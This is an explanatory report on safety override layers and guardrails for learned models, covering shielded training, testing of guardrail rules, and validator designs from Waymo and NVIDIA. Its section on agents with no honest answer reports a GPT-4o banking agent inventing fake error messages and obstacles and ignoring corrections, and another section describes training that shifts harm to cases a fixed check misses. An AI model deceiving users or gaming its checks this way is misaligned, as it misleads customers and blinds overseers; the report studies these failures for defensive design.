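| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than another three million samples of ordinary training. This suggests that the situations around an override are especially useful to learn from, perhaps because they rarely come up in ordinary training. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the figures don't show how the rover would do on a new course.

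The improvement also wasn't steady. After 20,000 updates, the network made fewer unsafe proposals, but the rover ran out of time more often and its average reward was slightly lower than before retraining.

### When training behind the layer costs nothing

Training behind a layer lets the model explore without crashing and experience the system as it will be in use. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated agents crossed a slippery grid next to lava. Agents with a shield that allowed a risk of 1 or 0.1 per cent earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. Unshielded agents eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept falling in throughout training.

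Oh and colleagues proved that this protection need not reduce the model's final performance. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which replaces only actions after which safety could no longer be guaranteed. Such a filter never alters the best safe policy, so a model that learns this policy earns its full reward. No policy can earn more behind the filter, because every action that gets through is safe.

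In tests on a simulated wheeled robot with two tasks, one version of the filter ran a simulation before allowing each action to check whether the robot could still come to a safe stop afterwards. With this filter, the robot broke no safety rule in any of the five training runs on each task, and its final reward was at least as high as with training methods that used no filter. A version that relied on a learned estimate of safety allowed some violations, though fewer than the methods without a filter.

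The theorem assumes that the same filter stays on after training, so it does not conflict with the Snake results. It also requires a filter that isn't too cautious. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much that matters by comparing shields that become more permissive as they gather information with fixed versions that always assume the worst.

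In one simulation, a robot had to find a bridge and cross a river at night using a lamp. The robot with the adaptive shield learned to walk along the bank until the lamp revealed the bridge, and scored 4.2 on average. With the fixed shield, it never learned the task and scored −5.0. The unshielded robot scored 3.9 but fell into the river about 326 times during training, and still fell in occasionally afterwards. In an aircraft simulation, the unshielded model crashed 987 times on average in training and 25 times in testing, while neither kind of shield allowed a crash. The adaptive shield barely reduced the reward, but the fixed one reduced it by about a third.

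A cautious layer can prevent a model from ever seeing the situations it needs to learn from. Engineers who test the finished system may then blame the model for incompetence that the layer's assumptions caused.

### Optimising against a fixed check

Training tends to produce whatever behaviour earns reward and passes the check, even if it is harmful in ways the check doesn't measure. Suppose that out of a planner's million proposals, 990 would hit something ahead and 10 would pass too close to a cyclist. The layer's rule covers only obstacles ahead, so it catches 99 per cent of the harmful proposals.

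Engineers then retrain the planner with a penalty for every intervention. Its dangerous proposals involving obstacles ahead fall from 990 to 10. Proposals to squeeze past cyclists rise from 10 to 40, because they save time and never trigger a penalty. The harm that gets through has therefore quadrupled, even though a 99 per cent fall in interventions makes the retraining look successful. With its rules unchanged, the layer now catches only 10 of the 50 harmful proposals.

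A mild version of this occurred in tests of *ShieldNN* (2020), a filter that steers a simulated car away from obstacles. The filter is itself a neural network, but it has a safety proof. Cars that trained with it hit the kerb more often than cars that trained without it, during training and afterwards. The filter's rule covered obstacles but not kerbs. It is unclear whether the cars learned to drive closer to the kerb or the filter pushed them towards it. In either case, a count of obstacle collisions would not include the kerb hits.

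Protection can also make a risky strategy more attractive. In the Snake experiment, the networks trained with a shield learned to win mainly by cutting off the other snake instead of collecting apples at a distance. The game's rewards encouraged this, and the shield removed much of the danger of getting close. The strategy worked well with the shield on but probably contributed to the extra losses when the shield was removed.

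Penalising the model when the layer intervenes works best if engineers also track signs of harm that the layer doesn't check, such as kerb strikes or the distance to cyclists. If they add all of these measures to the training penalty, they lose their independent evidence that the model has improved.

### Agents with no honest answer

A language-model agent can respond to a layer without any retraining. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) studied agents whose rules left them no honest way to answer. An early test prompted the study. In it, a banking agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced three fake software error messages when a user threatened to end its connection. The agent carried on normally once the user backed off and offered to continue with a one-time password.

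In the main experiments, GPT-4o played bank employees while a second language model played an increasingly frustrated customer. A fixed set of permitted steps blocked what the customer wanted, such as seeing a bill. The researchers then added instructions that removed GPT-4o's honest options. They took away the billing data and told GPT-4o to stay in character. At stricter levels, they also stopped it from citing bank policy or taking back earlier claims.

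| Honest ways out | Turns | Turns with a fabricated obstacle | Sessions with any fabrication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some removed | 240 | 14 | 3 of 4 |
| All removed | 240 | 71 | 3 of 4 |

In one reply, the agent blamed a slow hand-off between the customer records and a "billing module". Its instructions mentioned no such module, only a screen with a loading symbol. The researchers counted no fabrications in 360 turns in which honest alternatives were still available. In those turns, the agent instead revealed information, stepped out of character or sent the customer elsewhere.

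The boundary is less sharp than these counts suggest. At an intermediate level, the researchers counted no fabrications in 60 turns but also report that the agent cited "audit restrictions" that were not in its instructions. The instructions also encouraged some of the behaviour by permitting plausible explanations, hinting at evasive strategies and, at the strictest level, including sample excuses and partial error messages for the agent to complete. The study covers only one model, which is now old.

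The agent became harder to correct once it had started inventing obstacles. When the researchers supplied the real balance before any fabrication, the agent used it. After two or more fabricated replies, it ignored the balance in all four trials. In two of those trials, run at the strictest level, the instructions forbade the agent to take back earlier claims, so it was partly following instructions when it ignored the correction. Each combination of timing and strictness had only one trial.

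The fixed steps blocked the forbidden request. But the model can give a false excuse without making a tool call, so someone reading a log of blocked calls would conclude that the layer was working while customers received false information about their bank.

The compliance officer did not fabricate at the less strict level, apparently because its formal style allowed replies such as "I am not authorised to comment". This suggests that designers could reduce fabrication by giving every agent a similar reply that is always permitted. Rodríguez and colleagues also propose checking before each reply whether the agent can satisfy all its rules at once, and comparing its claims with the system's records. They have not tested either idea.

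### Refusals that help the agent correct itself

Agents can also respond to a layer by doing better work. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 580 simulated office and customer-service tasks. Before each tool call, three checks looked for wrong or missing arguments, skipped necessary tools, and irrelevant or redundant calls. If a check failed, the agent received an explanation and could retry up to twice. If the second retry also failed, the system blocked the call and alerted a person.

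With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the checks turned 30 of 151 failed tasks into successes and 2 of 429 successful tasks into failures. Random variation between runs probably does not explain this result, because it should produce roughly equal numbers of changes in each direction. Across six models, the checks raised average scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points. Adding safety instructions to the agent's prompt had a smaller effect on every model and slightly lowered one model's score.

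Naik and colleagues call these checks rule-based, but each one relies on a judgement from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet also helped to write the tasks and judged the results, so some of the improvement could come from agents learning to produce what Sonnet rates highly. However, its judgements of the results matched people's in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

The test did not include refusals without explanations, so it cannot separate the benefit of the explanation from that of a second attempt. The LeanGuard tests compared refusals with and without feedback, using checks that were actually rule-based. Feedback recovered about half of the task success lost to bare refusals, although the effect varied between models.

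These results are compatible with the fabrication study because the agents faced different situations. Naik and colleagues discarded any task that a correct agent could not complete, so an agent that received an explanation always had an acceptable action available. Rodríguez and colleagues deliberately removed the acceptable answers. Explaining what is wrong with a tool call helps if the agent can fix the call; otherwise, the agent needs permission to say that it can't and stop.

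## Testing the layer and maintaining its rules

An override layer needs its own tests, because good results from the learned model are weak evidence that the layer works when the model is wrong. Engineers start with the easiest tests, checking the rules against cases that someone else wrote and then deliberately altering the rules to see whether any test fails. Next they feed the layer faulty and late data, and finally they run the model, the layer and the fallback together. A wrong rule found at the first stage may take minutes to correct, but in a full simulation the same mistake can look like a fault in the planner or the brakes.

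### Cases written by someone else

Whoever writes the test cases should work from a description of the harm, not from the rules. A rule author who forgot about cyclists will probably leave them out of the tests too. The test writer should also record the right answer to each case before running it. Each kind of specification error described earlier, such as a poor stand-in or a missing exception, suggests cases to write. It helps to write them in pairs that differ in one detail. For example, a refund that the customer approved tests for a false intervention, and the same refund without approval tests for a missed one.

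Some test cases have to stay hidden from the people who maintain the rules, because a case they have used to correct a rule can no longer test how the rules handle new cases. AgentTrust's rules, for example, did far worse on new actions than on familiar ones.

Software can generate far more test cases than people can write. It can't supply the right answer for each case, but it can check whether parts of a system that should agree do agree. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) applies this method to Oathpost, a tool-call guardrail that Shaw built. Calls can reach Oathpost at four entry points, such as a wrapper inside the agent's program or a proxy on the network, and the same policy should apply at each. Shaw replayed 180 written cases and 1,360 generated ones. The results matched wherever an entry point could carry the case, except in five generated cases where an unusual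 argument value made one entry point skip the policy check. Depending on its settings, the software then either refused the call without recording a decision or failed to stop it. None of the written cases had revealed this defect.

That entry point could handle only 23 per cent of the cases, mostly because of how Shaw had configured the test software. Agreement on those cases is not evidence about the rest of the policy.

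### Changing the rules on purpose

Tests can pass because the rules are right or because the tests are weak. Mutation testing helps distinguish these cases by running the tests on mutants, which are copies of the software with one small deliberate change each, such as a deleted condition. A test "kills" a mutant when the change alters the test's result. If no result changes, the mutant survives, and the tests might also miss a real mistake of the same kind.

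For example, a car's layer might brake for any obstacle within 31 metres, which is 25 metres of stopping distance plus 6 metres for delays. A mutant that leaves out the 6 metres would brake only for obstacles within 25 metres. If the tests place obstacles only at 10 and 100 metres, both versions brake for the first and ignore the second, so the tests don't detect the mutant. A test with an obstacle at 28 metres would detect it, because only the original version would brake.

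Oathpost evaluates each call with two separately written programs and gives no decision if they disagree about which rules the call breaks. Shaw made 350 mutants of these programs and the code they share. Of the mutants that would load, 66 per cent made the two programs disagree on at least one test case, and 25 per cent were not detected by any case. Five mutants in the shared code changed both programs' answers in the same way. Only cases with a written answer caught those five, because the generated cases test only whether the programs agree.

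The 25 per cent is an upper limit on undetected faults, because some mutants behave exactly like the original. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes that no general method can identify all such mutants. It recommends choosing mutants by the safety requirements of the whole system. For example, a surviving mutant that shortens the braking distance matters more than one that rewords a log message.

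The same method works on software that checks rules. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system that extracts access policies from prose. Its developers tested their checker with eight kinds of mutant, and it missed every mutant of one kind. After they made each link in the extracted policy include a reference to its source sentences, the checker detected all of them.

Mutants can also reveal how few tests check a particular protection. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) reports switching off five protections in an agent's governance software, one at a time. All 43 tests had passed beforehand. One mutant made 15 tests fail, but two others made only two fail. The paper warns that five mutants are too few to establish that the tests are adequate.

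### Faulty sensors and late answers

The first two stages usually give the layer accurate, timely inputs. In fault injection, engineers instead freeze a reading at its last value, shift it, drop it or delay it, and record when the layer stops working. Frozen readings deserve particular attention because they can look normal, as the readings from the iced vanes on the Lufthansa aircraft did at first.

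Calculating the expected result beforehand is useful. Suppose an obstacle appears 35 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second that needs 25 metres to stop. The total delay before braking can be at most 0.5 seconds. If the normal delay is 0.3 seconds, the layer should still prevent a collision with up to 0.2 seconds added. If the car hits the obstacle with only 0.1 seconds added, the real delay is longer or the brakes are weaker than the engineers assumed.

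When the model and the layer share a sensor, a fault introduced for testing has to reach both. The simulated faults in the Perception Simplex tests did not reach both. Engineers should also stop the layer's program during a run to check that the system fails open or closed as they intended.

In tool-call guardrails, software that passes on an incomplete request is the equivalent of a bad sensor. Shaw injected ten kinds of fault at three of Oathpost's entry points, and the tests flagged all 2,660 cases in which a fault could make an observable difference. One fault removed a call's arguments before the policy check. In 97 of the 217 cases with this fault, the decision stayed the same, and the tests caught the problem only by comparing the original request with the one that arrived. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shaw took the faults from a list that the tests were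 built to catch.

### Running the whole system

The last stage covers whether, after a rejection, the fallback works, the model performs properly when it regains control, and the system still does its job. Five measures cover most of this.

| Measure | What to report |
| --- | --- |
| Missed interventions | Share of harmful proposals that the layer let through, for each kind of harm |
| False interventions | Share of acceptable proposals that it overrode, and the number per hour or per task |
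| Delay | Time from the sensor reading or tool call until the fallback takes effect, including the slowest runs |
| Successful recovery | Share of warranted interventions that ended in a safe state |
| Completed tasks | Share of tasks finished with the layer on and with it off |

A layer can do well on one measure by doing badly on another. For example, a layer that rejects everything never misses a needed intervention, but it also prevents every task from being completed. Testers need to report false interventions both per hour and as a percentage of checks, because in the earlier example one wrong rejection in 100,000 checks meant 360 in 1,000 hours.

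### What 300 clean cases can establish

Suppose a layer stops the harm in all 300 independent dangerous cases. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If it were 1 per cent, the chance of getting through 300 cases without a miss would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5 per cent. The test therefore gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1 per cent. In general, after n cases without a miss:

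upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Independent cases without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (one in 10,000) |

A single miss considerably raises the number of cases needed. With one miss in 300 cases, the bound is about 1.6 per cent, and lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 47,000 cases with no more than that one miss.

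The cases also have to be independent. If 300 cases consist of 30 scenes with ten small variations each, and the layer passes or fails all ten variations of a scene together, the test has only 30 independent cases and the bound is 9.5 per cent. The bound also applies only to the mix of situations the cases came from, so 300 dry-weather cases cannot bound the miss rate in fog.

The layer is also hard to test because it makes a difference only when the model proposes something harmful, which a good model rarely does. In the earlier example for the Eckhardt and Lee model of shared failures, the learned model failed in 0.51 per cent of situations. A random sample of 300 situations would contain one or two of those failures, and collecting 300 failures would take about 59,000 situations. The layer in that example would miss about 147 of those 300 failures.

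Test cases should therefore include many situations in which the model already fails. Engineers can collect these from incidents, human takeovers, and simulations with the layer switched off. A test set collected this way does not reflect how often each situation occurs on the road, so the layer's miss rate on it is not a rate per hour of driving. The set also goes out of date when engineers retrain the model, because the new version may fail in different situations.

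### A simulated robot and its preset miss rate

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, used simulation to test a complete layer for a robot arm on a mobile base. The layer checks each action a planning agent requests, monitors the action while it runs, and manages recovery if something goes wrong. Half of the 1,000 trials contained a forbidden request. In the other half, the researchers introduced a violation during a permitted action, such as too much force or a person coming too close.

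| Result | Rate |
| --- | --- |
| Forbidden requests blocked | 96.2% |
| Permitted requests wrongly blocked | 0% |
| Violations detected during an action | 61.3% |
| Violations detected when a person came too close | 24.8% |
| Successful recoveries | 90.7% |
| Successful returns to an earlier safe state | 53.3% |

The layer therefore missed 38.7 per cent of violations during actions, and about three quarters of those involving a person. These figures do not measure a real detector, because the simulation decided at random whether the layer detected each violation. The researchers set the chance of detection at 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent, depending on which of four environments the robot was in. Those rates average 60 per cent, so the measured detection rate of 61.3 per cent largely reflects the researchers' own settings.

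The low figure for people has a similar cause. The layer checked for people only in the environment that the robot was supposed to share with them, where the preset rate was 90 per cent. That environment made up a quarter of the trials, so the expected result is 22.5 per cent, close to the 24.8 per cent measured. Qin and colleagues say that the layer ignores people elsewhere by design, and they acknowledge this as a limitation. It is serious because a real person can walk into an area where the designers expected nobody. The overall figure of 61.3 per cent does not show this gap, so miss rates need to be broken down by kind of harm.

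When Qin and colleagues set the detection rate to 100 per cent in every environment, the layer detected 96.4 per cent of violations and the robot never continued unsafely. They say greater sensitivity would cause more false alarms, but their comparison of settings does not include a false-alarm rate, so the most sensitive setting looks best. The zero false rejections in their table cover only requests checked before an action starts. They attribute this result to the clear line between permitted and forbidden requests in their simulation, and expect false rejections in real use.

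### Four designs for motorway driving

Some questions, such as how many checkers a car should have, arise before anything can be tested. Engineers can instead calculate how each design would respond as its parts fail. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs for a Highway Pilot, a system that drives on motorways without human supervision.

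| Design | How it works |
| --- | --- |
| Triple modular redundancy | Three complete driving systems vote on what to do |
| Channel-wise | One checker judges both the driving system and the fallback, and the car stops after any single failure |
| Layer-wise | The driving system and the fallback each have a checker, and the car can drive on if only the fallback side fails |
| AD-EYE | A checker sets limits for the driving system, but nothing checks the fallback's output |

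The calculation assumed that each complex part fails once in 100,000 hours on average, and each simple part, such as a voter, once in a million hours. These failure rates were estimates made without field data, and the model left out repairs.

No design was best on every measure. The layer-wise design had the lowest risk of a dangerous failure over the operating periods studied, up to 35,000 hours. AD-EYE was the most likely to eventually end in a safe stop. Voting kept the car in service longest if the three systems rarely disagreed while working properly. If they disagreed often, voting had the highest risk of a dangerous failure and the shortest service life. Designs that keep the car driving after a part fails offer longer service, but a second failure can then be dangerous.

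Drago and colleagues also varied the share of failures with a common cause, from 5 per cent up to 15 or 20 (the paper gives both figures). A larger share made the average time to failure longer, because the researchers held each part's total failure rate fixed, so one shared failure replaced several separate ones. By their formula, three parts that each fail once in 100,000 hours have their first failure after an average of about 34,500 hours if 5 per cent of failures are shared, and about 38,500 hours if 20 per cent are. The ranking of the designs by time to failure did not change, and each design's chance of ending safely stayed nearly the same.

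This is weak evidence that common causes are unimportant. The model left out any failures that voters and selectors share with other components. It also spread failures evenly over time, whereas fog or an unfamiliar object can cause a driving system and its checker to fail in the same scene. The assumed success rate of the last-resort emergency stop had a clearer effect, especially on AD-EYE and the channel-wise design, which depend on it most.

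### When a new rule reverses a right decision

A rule added after an incident can break something that used to work, which programmers call a regression. Suppose an agent emails a confidential price list to a competitor, and someone adds a rule that blocks all attachments sent outside the company. The rule passes the test written for that incident because it would have stopped the leak, but it also blocks every invoice to a customer. The basic defence is to record past correct decisions and replay them before each change goes live.

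*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this for tool-call guardrails. A language model converts each agent action into a record with fixed fields, such as the recipient and the sensitivity of the data. Rules then test those fields and allow or refuse the action. When feedback reveals mistakes, another language model proposes up to 30 changes to the rules. The verifier, which is ordinary software, rejects any version of the rules with a malformed rule or two rules that could produce opposite decisions for the same record.

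VEPA can accept a change that reverses some correct decisions. It gives each remaining version one score for the mistakes it repairs and another for the correct decisions it preserves, then picks the version whose lower score is highest.

A new rule also needs supporting evidence before it can decide anything. By default, it goes live after 13 past cases that agree with it and none that contradict it. One contradiction raises the requirement to about 32 supporting cases. The median estimate of the rule's error rate must be below 5 per cent, and the true rate is about as likely to be above that estimate as below it. Nguyen and colleagues chose the median so that rules would become active sooner. By the sampling formula above, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is about 21 per cent after 13 cases without a contradiction, and lowering it to 5 per cent takes 59 such cases. The 13 may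 include the cases that prompted the rule, but Nguyen and colleagues suggest counting only later cases when the stakes are higher.

VEPA was tested on recorded agent runs from three safety benchmarks, with feedback on half of the cases after each round. Across the combined stream, its updates reversed 3.8 per cent of previously correct decisions, compared with 6.6 to 12.7 per cent for four other methods that learn from feedback. VEPA also had the highest F1 score, a measure that penalises both wrong permissions and wrong refusals, at 0.86 out of 1 against 0.80 for the next best method. That comparison covers only actions to which VEPA's active rules applied. In a separate test that counted every uncovered action as an error, removing the verifier lowered the score by 0.13, more than removing any other part.

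At a regression rate of 3.8 per cent, 38 of every 1,000 correct decisions become wrong. Before the change goes live, a person should review every reversal that would allow an action the layer used to refuse, even if there are too many reversals to check them all by hand.

VEPA's guarantees apply only after the language model has produced the record. They ensure that active rules are well formed, never contradict one another and always give the same answer for the same record. If the parser labels an outside recipient as a colleague, the rules will correctly apply the policy for colleagues and allow the confidential file to be sent. An attacker who controls text in the conversation might cause such an error deliberately.

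Missing information can have the same effect. When the parser can't determine a field's value, it writes "unknown", which VEPA treats as an ordinary value. A rule that allows messages to any recipient who is "not external" will therefore allow messages to an unknown recipient, unless the rule also excludes "unknown".

By the last round, between 11 and 20 per cent of actions, depending on the benchmark, matched no active rule. In one version of the system, another language model decides these actions, and the guarantees don't cover its decisions either. Rules can also refer only to the fixed fields, so if a new danger depends on something that no field records, no rule can refer to it until someone extends the format.

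The parser therefore needs regression tests too. If engineers store and replay only the finished records, a new version of the parser can misread every message without any test failing. Replaying the original conversations tests the parser and the rules together.

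## Deciding how much authority the rules should have

Designers can give rules final authority over some decisions and less authority over others. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks a self-driving car's lane, and a traffic rule forbids crossing the solid line beside the lane. The learned planner proposes to cross the line once the oncoming lane is clear, as most human drivers would. What the car does next depends on how much authority the rule has.

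| Arrangement | What happens behind the lorry | Failure it reduces | Failure it adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute veto | The car stays put | Harmful proposals that a correct rule covers | A bad rule blocks good proposals, and nothing can correct it |
| Veto with human appeal | The car asks a remote worker | False interventions that would otherwise last | Delays, queues and careless approvals |
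| Filter whose strictness varies with confidence | The car crosses, keeping more clearance if the planner is unsure | Needless corrections of a competent model | Too little margin when the model is confident and wrong |
| Rules that adapt to measured conditions | The rule permits crossing once sensors find the lane blocked | Fixed rules that do not suit the conditions | A wrong measurement loosens the rule |
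| Learned validator | A second model judges this particular crossing | Mistakes in cases that no rule describes | Errors shared with the planner, and verdicts that nobody can prove correct |
| No separate layer | The car crosses | False interventions | Nothing catches the planner's mistakes |

Appealing to a human reviewer works only while reviewers can keep up with the requests, which Waymo's staff could not do during the San Francisco blackout. With software agents, the reviewer also needs to see the original records, because an agent that an attacker has manipulated may write a persuasive case for the payment that the guardrail has just blocked.

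### Waymo's validator and NVIDIA's second stack

Driving companies disagree about how far to trust a single learned model. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, calls an independent onboard validation layer "non-negotiable". The layer monitors every path the main system proposes and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

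Waymo also describes this validator as "AI-based". The validator checks paths against physical constraints and traffic laws, using techniques such as reinforcement learning. Even a fixed limit can depend on a learned estimate of where other road users are. Waymo does not explain which parts of the validator are learned, so it may be closer to a learned validator than to a set of rules with a veto.

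The layer's independence is also uncertain. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025), a separate layer verifies the paths, but the large model behind the driving software produces both the paths and "signals for trajectory validation". If the validator relies heavily on those signals, it could repeat the planner's errors, as other learned checkers do.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, gave the company's reasons in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. He said that even the best models hallucinate and that a car cannot undo a mistake by reloading. He added that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data into driving commands, but they did not meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates. Neither the interview nor the August post gives figures for that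 comparison. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing.

NVIDIA sells driving software that runs two complete systems side by side, an end-to-end model called Alpamayo and what it calls a classical stack, with separate perception and planning. In a January 2026 keynote, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, chief executive Jensen Huang said that a "policy and safety evaluator" chooses between them. It lets Alpamayo drive when it is confident that the model can handle the situation safely. Otherwise, control goes back to the classical stack.

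By this account, the evaluator makes the final decision, not the classical stack. The design resembles Simplex, but the switch Huang described depends on confidence rather than on whether the backup can still recover. If the evaluator is confident and wrong, Alpamayo keeps control. Huang did not say whether the evaluator is itself a learned model.

Some rules may still apply while Alpamayo drives. NVIDIA wrote in June 2026 that its robotaxi software includes "deterministic, rule-based functions" such as automatic emergency braking, but did not explain what happens when these functions and the model disagree. The classical stack may not be entirely rule-based, although the trade publication TechInformed describes it that way. In its safety report, NVIDIA says the older, modular approach to driving used several neural networks for perception.

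The Mercedes-Benz CLA, the first car with this software, is also a weak test of the arrangement. NVIDIA classes the system as level 2 driver assistance, so a human driver must supervise both stacks and can overrule them.

### The case for end-to-end learning

Many rules fail because nobody can list every situation in advance, and the best argument for end-to-end learning starts from the same problem. Huang said in the keynote that no company could collect every scenario that might occur in every country. However, most rare scenes consist of ordinary parts. A model that has learned the parts and can reason about them may handle a combination that no engineer foresaw, such as a police officer waving traffic past a fallen tree.

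NVIDIA's safety report adds that a unified model avoids overcomplicated pipelines and responds to the scene as a whole. In a modular system, each part passes on only what its designers thought the next part would need. Useful information can be lost this way. Uber's software in Tempe, for example, discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

Waymo accepts much of this argument. In its August post, it says that its early specialised modules would have become impossible to maintain at scale, and that large models let data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what matters. Its December post gives an example that favours learned judgement over a geometric rule. If a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane beside it is clear, a check for obstacles would let the car drive past. Waymo's vision-language model can recognise the danger and prompt the car to take another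 route.

Taken further, the argument also counts against a rule-based veto, since hand-written categories bring back the simplifications that the model was meant to avoid. NVIDIA does not draw that conclusion. Huang said the second stack is there because nobody could know Alpamayo was perfectly safe without driving it forever. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as going further than Waymo with end-to-end networks, but a network that outputs steering commands can still have a separate check after it.

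The argument is strong against rules that prescribe how to drive, such as never crossing a solid line, but much weaker against rules based on physical limits. A car that needs 25 metres to stop needs that distance whatever the obstacle is, so a narrow rule about stopping distance does not depend on anyone having foreseen the scene.

### A filter that tightens when the model is unsure

NVIDIA's evaluator uses confidence to choose who drives. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, proposed in October to use it only to choose how strict a safety filter should be. Their filter never switches off. It always applies the barrier condition for computers that act in steps, described earlier:

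h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

- h is the car's clearance from the edge of the track if it began the best of its three emergency manoeuvres now. In all three it brakes to a stop, steering straight, fully left or fully right.
- γ (gamma) is the largest share of that clearance the car may use up in one step. It ranges from 0.08 when the filter has no trust in the model to 0.55 when it has full trust.

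With 2 metres of clearance, the strictest setting requires the car to keep at least 1.84 metres at the next step, and the most permissive requires 0.9 metres. Because every setting meets the same basic safety condition, the filter can switch between them at any time without losing its safety guarantee. If the filter's other assumptions hold, a wrong confidence score can therefore waste time but cannot cause a crash.

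Those are the usual assumptions that the model of how the car moves and the limit on outside disturbances are correct, that perception is accurate, and that the car starts in a safe state. Outside the operating domain, a stricter setting provides no guarantee and only leaves more room for error.

Borquez and Fisac tested the idea on a simulated race car. They trained its driving model on tracks with gentle left-hand corners, then ran it on tracks with much sharper corners, some of them right-hand. A second network estimated confidence by compressing and rebuilding each laser scan, a task it does badly when the scene is unfamiliar. In half the tests, they cut the tyres' grip by 43 per cent without adjusting the filter. Each figure below comes from 60 laps.

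| Filter | Crashes with normal grip | Lap time | Crashes with low grip | Lap time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | none finished |
| Always strict | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10, and 2 laps timed out | 31.9 s |
| Strictness set by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

The adjustable filter was as safe as the strict one and slightly faster than either fixed filter. Using the strict filter all the time added at most 1.2 seconds a lap, or about 4 per cent. But sixty laps without a crash are consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 5 per cent, even if the laps were independent.

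The low-grip result depended partly on luck. The confidence network cannot detect grip. Its score dropped at the sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and poor grip happened to matter most there. On an icy corner with a familiar shape, confidence would stay high and the filter would stay permissive. Borquez and Fisac expect the method to help outside the operating domain only if confidence is low where the filter's model is wrong.

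### Rules that follow measured conditions

An adaptive rule changes with driving conditions, much as Koopman and colleagues proposed separate braking values for different conditions. If a car can measure the grip of the road, the layer can assume braking of 8 metres per second squared on a dry road and 5 on a wet one. At 20 metres per second, the required stopping distance rises from 25 metres to 40 in the wet. But if the sensor wrongly indicates a dry road, the rule allows 25 metres when the car needs 40. It is safer to assume the wet value unless there is good evidence that the road is dry.

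Adapting a shield is harder because software normally computes it for one fixed specification. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. Preparing a shield for every combination of 20 possible obstacles would require more than a million. Its method instead prepares one shield for each obstacle and combines the relevant ones as the robot runs.

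The software combines shields by keeping only the actions that all of them allow. This can leave the robot with no action, for example if the shield for a shelf requires it to turn right and the shield for a pillar requires it to turn left. The software therefore treats such states as dangerous and repeats the elimination it uses to compute a single shield.

In simulation, the robot never hit an obstacle. Updating the shield took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than computing a new one. A few seconds would be far too long for a car at 20 metres per second, but the robot can wait because its current shield treats all unseen space as blocked and stays in force until a new shield covers the robot's position. The robot makes slower progress as a result. The guarantee depends on the obstacles standing still and belonging to the set the designers prepared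 for.

### Rules, scores and a language model as deciders

For software agents, a designer also has to choose what applies the policy. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) gave the same facts to three systems. The first used logical rules, such as denying any tool that can both run commands and reach the network. The second was a conventional program that added up risk scores and compared them with thresholds. The third was gpt-oss-120b, an open language model from OpenAI, given written policy instructions.

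In one test, each decider had to judge whether an agent should have access to a tool at all. Eight of the 16 tools were harmless, and eight were malicious variants of real tools that kept the original descriptions. The deciders received more evidence at each stage. Each cell gives the number of malicious tools rejected, then the number of harmless tools rejected.

| Evidence available | Logical rules | Risk scores | Language model |
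| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description only | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| Plus requests to the operating system | 5 and 0 | 5 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Plus effects seen in a trial run | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 |
| Plus analysis of the source code | 7 and 2 | 8 and 5 | 7 and 2 |

Evidence mattered more than the type of decider. With descriptions alone, the rules rejected as many harmless tools as malicious ones. After a trial run, all three deciders did equally well. Source code helped the rules detect another malicious tool, but it also revealed powerful functions in harmless tools, such as running programs and capturing the screen. The table understates the drawbacks of the rules, because they never admitted a harmless tool without restrictions.

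In another test, all three deciders correctly judged all 20 uses of tools in particular tasks. Ravindran and Deochake designed these cases together with the rules, so the perfect scores show mainly that the deciders carried out the policy as intended. Without the explicit rules in its instructions, the language model got 15 right, blocking four acceptable uses and allowing one harmful one. The scoring program missed four of the eight multi-step cases without its rules about combinations. In one such combination, an agent reads customer records with one approved tool and then posts an update to an outside service with another.

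The logical rules always give the same answer to the same facts, and a person can trace which rule produced it, but as Ravindran and Deochake put it, "determinism is not the same as correctness". The language model received neatly organised facts, so its good results do not show that it could apply a long policy to an ordinary conversation.

### How language models misapply written rules

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested that harder task with 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. For each conversation, a model read a policy and had to list every rule the chatbot had broken. The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules. Policies at the next level had about 29 rules, including exceptions and conditions, and the hardest policies were rewritten using invented concepts. The table shows the share of conversations in which a model's list was exactly right.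 GPT-OSS-Safeguard is an OpenAI model built to apply policies that its users supply.

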